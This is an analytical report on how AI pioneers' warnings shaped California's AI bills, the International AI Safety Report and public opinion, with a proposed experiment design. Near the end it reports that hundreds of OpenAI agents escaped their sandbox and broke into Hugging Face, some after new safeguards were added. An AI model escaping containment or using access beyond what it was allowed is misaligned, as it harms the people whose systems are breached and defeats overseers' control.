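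Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that Hinton had also signed a statement by employees of leading AI companies supporting the bill. Two days later LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of AI's near-term abilities, which he attributed to inexperience and wild overestimates of their employer's lead. That may have been true of some of the employees, but it hardly described Hinton, who was 76 and had left Google. VentureBeat covered the exchange as a "battle of the AI titans" and said little about LeCun's views on testing whether models could help with weapons.

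### How politicians used Li's name

Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, came out against it the next day. According to Garrison Lovely's article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, both the letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi called Li "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Business groups also invoked Li's prestige, as in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, published by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce.

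Lovely also notes that neither *Fortune* nor the politicians mentioned Li's start-up, World Labs, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm leading the campaign against the bill. Pillay and Booth (2024), who first reported the professors' letter in *Time*, did mention the connection. It gave Li an interest in the outcome, though she had also spent years asking for more public money for university research and could easily have opposed the bill without a start-up. *Fortune* did disclose that Wiener's office had "facilitated" Bengio's article for the other side.

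Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again on 19 August, and their letter is the best evidence of how members of Congress reached their position. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) do not mention Li. They cite the House science committee's staff, 15 hearings since 2019, and the testimony of the linguist Emily Bender, which they say contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Bender had testified in October 2023, before the bill existed. She, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were among the critics who had told regulators to concentrate on present harms. Lofgren and Eshoo likewise complained that the bill dealt with speculative misuse instead of scams and non-consensual pornography. Gebru and her colleagues had wanted governments to be tougher on AI companies, but a version of their argument was now helping companies avoid a law.

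This suggests that Lofgren and Eshoo would have opposed the bill even without Li's influence. Li may have mattered more to Pelosi, who had less of a record on AI. But Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter. Some of the bill's supporters suspected that this explained Pelosi's intervention, but nobody has shown that it did.

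### The veto

The bill easily passed both chambers. The professors' letter came too late to influence the state Senate's vote in May, though senators may already have known what Hinton and Bengio thought. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) cites a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill. Musk and more than a hundred Hollywood figures wanted Newsom to sign it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up fund Y Combinator opposed it.

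Some of the opposition was dishonest. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a newsletter article strongly in favour of the bill, accuses Andreessen Horowitz of making several false claims about it and says the firm hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. Y Combinator said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called categorically false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying across dozens of bills in the first half of the year. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

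Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and named no researcher on either side in his message to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, not by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

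These reasons do not fit together very well. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason for a broader bill, yet Newsom also complained that this one applied strict standards to basic functions. Wiener protested that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A year later, despite his objection to size thresholds, Newsom signed a law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

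Ng (2024), who opposed the bill, thanked LeCun for his advocacy and Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He also thanked investors, a legal analyst and the head of Y Combinator. People who have just won a campaign tend to share credit generously, but probably no single scientist stopped the bill. Jacobin blames an industry pressure campaign for the veto. That explanation fits Newsom's record of siding with technology companies, though he had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding month, including some the companies disliked.

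### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help write California's guardrails for AI, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) calls Li the "godmother of AI" in its opening sentence. Her article was not the only reason for her appointment, since her institute had worked with the state since Newsom's 2023 order on AI and had helped to hold a summit with him, according to Stanford HAI. But none of the three leaders was a supporter of the bill, though Newsom could have chosen one.

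When the city manager of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced the same problem in 1976, he kept both camps off his board, but Newsom made one of the bill's most famous opponents a co-lead of his group. The group's procedure partly made up for this. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to circulate a draft and take comments from anyone, and Bengio was among the reviewers of the draft that came out in March 2025.

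The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June. It takes no position on any particular bill. It covers the dispute among the pioneers in one short sentence, saying that experts disagree on the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harms, and then assumes that California must prepare anyway. It also recommends that policymakers count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. This was a concession to Bengio and Hinton's side, since opponents of SB 1047 had complained that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical.

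Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert group's main principles (2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | Supported | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Supported | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Supported | Yes |
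| Checks by outsiders | Annual audit | Supported | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | Not mentioned | No, only fines for breaking the law's own rules |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), saying that it moved towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report. The table suggests that a famous expert had less influence on the statute than this implies, because almost everything in SB 53 was already in SB 1047. In a letter to the Assembly in August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had said they liked the whistleblower protections, the computing cluster and the public reporting, and all three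 survived. A reader of that letter could have predicted most of SB 53 before the expert group first met.

The group may still have made the compromise easier to reach by giving Newsom a respectable reason to sign much of what he had vetoed. Other things had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and signing an AI law had become a way for a Democratic governor to oppose President Trump. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office announced the group's report as an answer to that plan, which the US Senate then rejected 99 to 1.

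### Hinton's Nobel Prize

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024, nine days after Newsom's veto. If the prize made lawmakers listen to him more, the effect should show up in later events.

Hinton already had a good deal of access to officials and the press before he won the Nobel Prize. In May 2024 he told the BBC that Downing Street officials had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income to deal with lost jobs. *60 Minutes*, the most-watched American news magazine, had interviewed him a year before the prize. The immediate coverage of the prize contained little that was new. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024), a *Fortune* profile published two days after the announcement, took its Hinton quotations about danger from interviews he had given in 2023.

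Hinton's allies did not always mention his Nobel Prize either. In a 2025 letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues backed another California bill, SB 813, under which independent bodies would certify AI systems as safe. The letter listed Hinton's affiliation as the University of Toronto and did not mention the Nobel. But journalists began calling him a Nobel laureate almost immediately, a title that readers who had never heard of the Turing Award would understand.

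Comparing Hinton's press coverage with Bengio's would be a better way to estimate the effect of Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024 than counting articles before and after it, since coverage of AI was growing anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that Hinton appeared in 200 articles in the three months before the prize and 420 in the three months after, while Bengio went from 150 to 225. Hinton's coverage would have grown by a factor of 2.1 and Bengio's by 1.5, so the prize might account for a factor of 2.1 ÷ 1.5, or 1.4. A real comparison would be flawed because Bengio drew extra attention of his own when he published a large official report in January 2025.

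### An official report on a disputed subject

In his October 2023 speech Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC. The governments at Bletchley agreed, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The panel's *International AI Safety Report* came out in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

A team of more than 30 writers led by Yoshua Bengio drafts the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on the draft. Senior advisers, companies and campaign groups also comment, and the writers decide which comments to accept. China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, but the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, is not listed among the nominating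 governments.

Governments also nominate experts to the IPCC, but there they review the summary for policymakers line by line and must all accept the wording before it is published. This is slow, but it makes the summary harder for a government to disown. Governments do not approve the AI report. Bengio has final responsibility for it, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government. A minister can therefore cite it as a well-reviewed synthesis by independent experts, but cannot say that the world's governments have agreed to it.

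The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement mostly by describing it. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition again reports wide disagreement. This is more accurate than pairing Hinton with LeCun because it includes experts with views in between. It does not show legislators how many experts hold each view, though the surveys of researchers could provide at least a rough estimate. The interim edition also printed objections from individuals, including Ireland's representative, who complained that the language might make humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did.

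Bengio's position as chair is awkward because he is a leading figure on one side of the dispute. His senior advisers partly offset this because they hold a range of views. They include Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology. LeCun is not an adviser, although Meta, his employer until late 2025, reviewed the text.

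A chair can also influence a report through the choice of subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They explain that a new UN panel will assess the broader issues, but officials who rely on this report alone will read much more about Bengio's concerns than about Gebru's.

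The California group took its definition of artificial general intelligence from Bengio's report. Its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the writing group for the 2026 edition of Bengio's international report. Lawmakers who see the two documents agree are therefore not getting two entirely independent opinions.

### Paris, and a call for a ban

Bengio published the first full edition on 29 January 2025 to inform a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The French hosts had changed the name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration with little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain explained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and had too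 little on national security.

The worried scientists had more official standing in Paris than at Bletchley. Governments had commissioned Bengio's report, and Hinton had won a Nobel Prize. But governments took up less of their argument. Sunak had lost office in July 2024, and President Joe Biden had left in January 2025. Weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rivalled American ones, which made many politicians more anxious about falling behind than about safety.

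On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people well outside the field, such as Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

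Climate sceptics used expert disagreement as a reason for governments to wait. The statement's demand for a consensus has the opposite effect, because companies would have to wait for as long as the experts remained divided. LeCun's dispute with Hinton would therefore help keep the ban in place. LeCun could fairly object that engineers rarely agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built a version of it, so the condition might never be met. Supporters of the statement would probably answer that people should wait for agreement before building a machine that might escape their control.

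No government adopted the ban in the following months. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the same month. Hinton and Bengio had supported the bill, but before signing it, Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53.

### Following the famous, or choosing among them

Prestige alone could not have guided lawmakers in California, where Turing Award winners disagreed and Li, the "godmother of AI", opposed two of the "godfathers". The politicians who cited a pioneer each cited one who agreed with them. Pelosi cited Li's standing and not Bengio's. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* described Hinton and Bengio as the "Godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time. A year later, when Senator Scott Wiener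 was promoting SB 53, his office introduced the report behind it as the work of a group led by the "godmother of AI". Li had opposed his last bill, but her group's conclusions supported the new one, and he needed the support of the governor who had appointed her.

The scientists still matter, since politicians would not repeat these titles if they thought nobody cared about them. Sunak's government also changed its position on AI considerably within a few months of 2023, when the best-known scientists and the company heads were saying the same thing and LeCun's objections had attracted little notice. By 2024 officials could find a famous expert to support either position. Prestige may influence lawmakers more when famous experts seem to agree, but one British case and one Californian case can't establish that, especially since the governments differed in many other ways.

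A week or two before he vetoed the bill, Newsom told an interviewer that he had stood backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over it, one saying "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". He said the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were, though he may have been joking. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in the state capital could not judge how the bill would affect the AI industry, and that a veto might have seemed safer when so many industry voices called the bill dangerous. By that account, the pioneers' disagreement affected the outcome because it left Newsom, who could not settle the technical question, free to go with the side he was more afraid of offending.

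## 2023 to 2026: tests of whom people believe about AI risk

Politicians call Hinton a godfather of AI, and Li a godmother, because they assume that voters care what such people think. Pollsters and social scientists have tested parts of that assumption by asking Americans whom they trust about AI and, in a few experiments, by giving people the same information from different sources. Hardly any of this work names a pioneer, so it mostly shows how people respond to types of speakers, such as scientists, journalists and company heads.

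### Able people whom the public half trusts

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared how American adults see three groups of scientists. Respondents scored each group from 1 to 5 on 13 measures, with higher scores more favourable. In November 2023, 1,538 people rated climate scientists. Another 1,555 rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024, and 1,716 rated the same two groups a year later. Five of the 13 average scores follow.

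| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Unintended consequences (a low score means people expect them) | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues count as part of prudence and blame for the poor overall rating. But the gap with scientists in general was slightly wider on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points against 0.52, and just as wide on shared values. On competence it was only 0.26. Americans seem to consider AI scientists competent but not quite trust them. Critics who question the pioneers' motives but not their expertise, as Huang does with Hinton, are therefore appealing to doubts the public already has.

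A low rating for AI scientists need not weaken their warnings. Someone who thinks AI scientists cause harm by accident already agrees with part of Hinton's warning, and may discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason. It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind, since an "AI scientist" could be a professor in Toronto or an engineer at OpenAI. Hinton won his Nobel Prize between the two surveys that asked about AI scientists, with no visible effect on their average trustworthiness score, which went from 2.99 to 2.97.

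Politics hardly affected ratings of AI scientists. Liberals scored climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but scored AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. Ideology and choice of news outlets together accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 7 per cent for AI scientists. This method would miss any effect of coverage that was much the same across outlets. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 2,519 adults in October 2025. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, 84 to 87 per cent called AI at least somewhat risky for society, and 69.5 per cent of all respondents expected its use in science and technology to have unintended harmful consequences. Many Americans have known for years which climate scientists their party sides with. They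 mostly had no such cue on AI, which should leave more room for an individual expert to persuade people in both parties.

Pollsters have also asked people directly whom they trust on AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, organised the pause letter and, a few weeks after the survey, launched the call for a ban on superintelligence. Respondents most trusted guidance on AI safety from university and non-profit researchers who work on AI, international organisations, and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, as did 30 per cent of those very concerned about AI's long-term effects.

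The institute has an interest in these answers, and the questionnaire favored its position. Respondents read that, according to many AI researchers, superhuman AI could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. LeCun denies that it could happen so quickly. The order of the published slides suggests that respondents read this claim before the question about trust, which may have made outside watchdogs more attractive to them.

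Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults from late May 2026. The network presented the results at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Respondents trusted independent scientists most to make decisions about AI, with 54 per cent trusting them "a lot" or "some", compared with 47 per cent for the general public, 41 per cent for state governments and 36 per cent for Congress. Only 13 per cent trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34 per cent trusted them "not at all". The network compares the 13 per cent with the 54 per cent, which exaggerates the contrast because the larger figure includes people who trust scientists only "some". When respondents had to choose between a company head and their member of Congress on regulating AI, 34 per cent chose the member of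 Congress, 26 per cent chose the company head, and 40 per cent weren't sure.

Hinton and Bengio fit the trusted categories well, whereas an audience could see LeCun as either a professor or a company founder. In theory, this gives their warnings an advantage over his views. But people may say they trust scientists and then form their opinions in some other way, which polls can't detect.

### The same facts from a scientist and from a newspaper

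The best test of messengers on AI so far was about electricity use rather than extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans at random into five groups. Two groups read a hopeful text about how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050. Two read a gloomy one about how adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. For each text, one group read that the figures came from scientists and the other that they came from a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

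The control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The gloomy text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about regulation, subsidies, household appliances and future use of chatbots. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one answer, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it, and with so many questions that could easily be chance. An earlier experiment on home heating, which they cite, also found that wording mattered a great deal and that the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

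This is fairly strong evidence that "a scientist" and "a journalist" are interchangeable when they report identical figures. It is weaker evidence about Hinton, because the texts named nobody. The news article was also reporting what scientists had found, so readers may have seen little difference between the two sources. Brodeur and colleagues planned the groups to be large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one.

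They also found that people who read the gloomy text about electricity became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although the text did not cover that subject. Bad news about one aspect of AI seems to worsen opinions of the rest. Public fear of AI could therefore rise after a run of stories about power stations or cheating in exams, even without warnings of extinction from the pioneers or anyone else.

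Telling people that scientists agree is another way to use scientists' authority. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with messages about scientific consensus on beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. This sequence follows the gateway belief model from climate research and has the same limitation. Only the message was randomly assigned, so the later associations may not be causal.

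The message worked more through beliefs among participants who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident that they could. A public quarrel among Turing Award winners might well create such doubt. However, researchers have no consensus on extinction that such a message could report.

### An expert opinion that lowered fear

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, has also tested common arguments for AI risk on the public. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) summarizes the arguments, one of which is that experts take the danger seriously. Grace and Young then polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the largest. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one argument, and estimated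 it again.

In the largest round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 65 per cent of people gave the same estimate of AI risk before and after seeing an argument, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, behind even a dummy argument about AI composing music.

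A reader's comment below the article offers a good explanation. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own starting estimates across the polls had an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Those who started well above 5 per cent had a reason to lower their estimates. On this reasoning, a famous expert's estimate can reassure people. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is mostly above the median in these polls and below the average, so it might frighten the half of an audience with lower estimates and reassure some of the rest.

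In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If the 28 who changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. These polls are the closest thing to a test of what happens when someone like LeCun answers every warning from someone like Hinton, and they suggest that a warning and its rebuttal together can leave people's estimates lower than before. The evidence is weak, however. Grace calls the polls "small and scrappy", the sample was very small, and the versions with and without counterarguments ran in different rounds, so other things may have differed.

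Experts were no easier to persuade. Field had the AI specialists in that survey read short texts on AI safety, and they rated an excerpt by Stuart Russell most favourably. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the warning is about, and who printed it

Extinction may be a poor subject for rousing the public, whoever raises it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly drawn messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

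Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. For jobs and children, messages that described a risk outside the reader's control did better than messages that appealed to consensus.

The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks the 18 messages, but without a control group it can't show how many of them, if any, persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they were looking for the most useful slogan. Their ranking is still compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction make people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, because people can believe a headline without signing a petition.

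Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press linked the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian to a chatbot. Search counts measure curiosity rather than conviction, but if the signatures of Hinton and Bengio had made millions of people want a law, more people would probably have searched for "AI regulation."

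Hearing the case for AI risk at length and in person may influence people more than reading a sentence. In March 2026 Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for the last 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

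The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The rise looks large partly because people chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Changes depended heavily on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

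Soares has no Turing Award, and few of the newcomers would have known him by reputation, so his arguments probably had some effect, though speaking at Harvard confers some prestige. But the event had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and the comparison omits about half of the 180 people in the room. Some of the rest may have answered out of politeness after an hour with him.

One test did include an AI "godfather", Hinton. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, recruited seven groups of 50 Americans. Each group read or watched one news item and answered the same questions before and after it. One item was a Fox News article reporting that Hinton, who still worked at Google at the time, thought it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

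The Hinton article was among the least effective. After reading it, about 30 per cent of people ranked AI higher among likely causes of human extinction or named it for the first time, compared with 52 per cent for an item from the *Economist* and 48 per cent for a *Time* article by Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wanted governments to shut down all large AI projects. Readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 percentage points after the Hinton article and by 11 after Yudkowsky's.

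These results are too weak to show that Yudkowsky persuades people better than Hinton. Only 55 per cent of the people who read the Fox article said they trusted the channel to some degree, against more than 80 per cent for the *Economist*, *Time*, CNN and CNBC, and the Observatory thinks this explains much of the gap. The items also differed in length and content. With groups of 50, the margin of error on such a difference is about 19 percentage points either way, and the gap between Hinton and Yudkowsky on the ranking question falls within it. Nobody answered the questions twice without seeing an item about AI, so some of the increase in every group may come from people mentioning what they had just read.

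Before showing participants anything, the Observatory asked them to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 7 per cent included AI in December 2022, and about 12 per cent did in April 2023. Hinton resigned in May, so his resignation did not cause the increase, which the Observatory attributes to the press coverage that followed ChatGPT.

### Three company heads and a break-in

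In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tried out famous names on focus groups, then dropped them from the script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how convincing they find a message from moment to moment.

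The script for the first sessions, on 28 and 29 July, argued that listeners should worry about an AI catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing. Conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024. For the sessions on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their sandbox and breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both conservatives and liberals, and concludes that people needed a real case of harm before the larger danger seemed plausible.

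That may be right, and it agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues' preference for the concrete. But Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear the names or the story, and at least two weeks of AI news separated the two rounds. In August, Engagious also replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber, which had done poorly in July, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also conceded that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001* in response. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. Engagious does not state how many people took part, who paid for the work, or what number "sizable" refers to.

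The failure of Musk, Altman and Amodei to sway conservatives also does not show that experts in general would fail. All three run companies that sell AI, and Americans say they trust company heads less than anyone else on the subject. Hinton, who does not sell AI, might have done better, or he might have done worse because fewer people know his name.

Participants in the July sessions supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If the same is true of the wider public, a pioneer who frightens people may add little support for a law, because most of that support already exists.

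### The experiment nobody has published

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing people who read Hinton's warning, people who read LeCun's dismissal and people who read both. It would not be hard to run. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups and give everyone the same neutral news item about a new AI system. One group would read only that item. The second would also read a paragraph in which Hinton warns that AI could escape human control, the third a paragraph of equal length in which LeCun calls this science fiction, and the fourth both paragraphs in random order. The text would introduce both men as Turing Award winners and leave out Hinton's Nobel Prize, which would give him an advantage unrelated to his argument.

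All participants would then state how worried they are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, what share of AI researchers they think are worried, and whether they would support a law requiring safety tests. Only a random half of the participants who read Hinton should see his percentage, since the AI Impacts polls suggest that seeing a number can lower the estimates of people whose initial estimates were higher.

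The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In the climate experiments, a consensus message typically moved worry or support for policy by 0.1 standard deviations or less, so 0.1 is a sensible target. Comparing two groups requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people in each, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 reflects the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For *d* = 0.1, this gives about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 across four groups. Brodeur and colleagues aimed for 394 per group because they were looking for an effect twice as large, and halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

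Testing whether disagreement has its own effect takes even more participants. Suppose, with invented figures, that average worry on a scale of 0 to 10 is 5.0 among people who read no expert, 5.4 among those who read only Hinton, and 4.8 among those who read only LeCun. If readers add the two influences, those who read both will average 5.2. An average of 4.9 would mean the dispute itself had calmed people, perhaps because they decided that nobody really knows, while 5.5 would mean they had treated it as a reason for caution.

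This comparison uses all four averages, each with its own random error. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error with 1,570 people per group is 2.5 × √(4/1,570), or about 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a comparison of two groups. A departure of 0.3 from the expected 5.2 would be just large enough to distinguish from random error. Researchers would need about 3,140 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a departure of 0.25 points (0.1 standard deviations).

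Even then the experiment would not separate the effect of Hinton's prestige from the effect of what he says. That would require three more groups to read the same paragraphs attributed to unnamed computer scientists, for a total of seven groups and, at 1,570 each, 10,990 people. Any difference in responses to Hinton's paragraph with and without his name would be the messenger effect that politicians and headline writers take for granted. Brodeur and colleagues paid their participants 75 cents each. At that rate, payments would total about $4,700 for four groups and about $8,200 for seven, before the recruiting platform's fees, so expense does not explain why nobody has run the experiment.

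A control group that had not already heard an expert's warnings would be the hardest part to arrange. By late 2026, many Americans had come across Hinton's warnings, and anyone following the news had also heard about Hugging Face. Researchers could ask participants at the end what they had heard before and compare those new to the warnings with the rest, as Soares and Kestin did at Harvard. For participants who had already heard them, the experiment would measure only the effect of one more warning.

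## August to December 2026: an unknown insider, company leaders and a president

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher little known outside his field, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. Hinton and Bengio had been giving much the same warning since 2023, but it had never drawn such a quick response from both American parties. By the end of the month, the heads of leading AI companies had asked for slower development and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. He then signed voluntary safety commitments with the industry.

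### A break-in and a conference

The alarm had an earlier cause than Coxon's post. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. Ma reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July break-in.

Hinton used these escapes as evidence on 5 August, when he shared a stage with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng at Ai4, a large industry conference in Las Vegas. He said AI systems were already "doing things people did not intend them to do". Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Li and Ng accepted that the security risks were real but were more worried about extreme rhetoric. Ng accused the leading laboratories of stirring up fear to get laws against open models. He had made nearly the same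 accusation in 2023.

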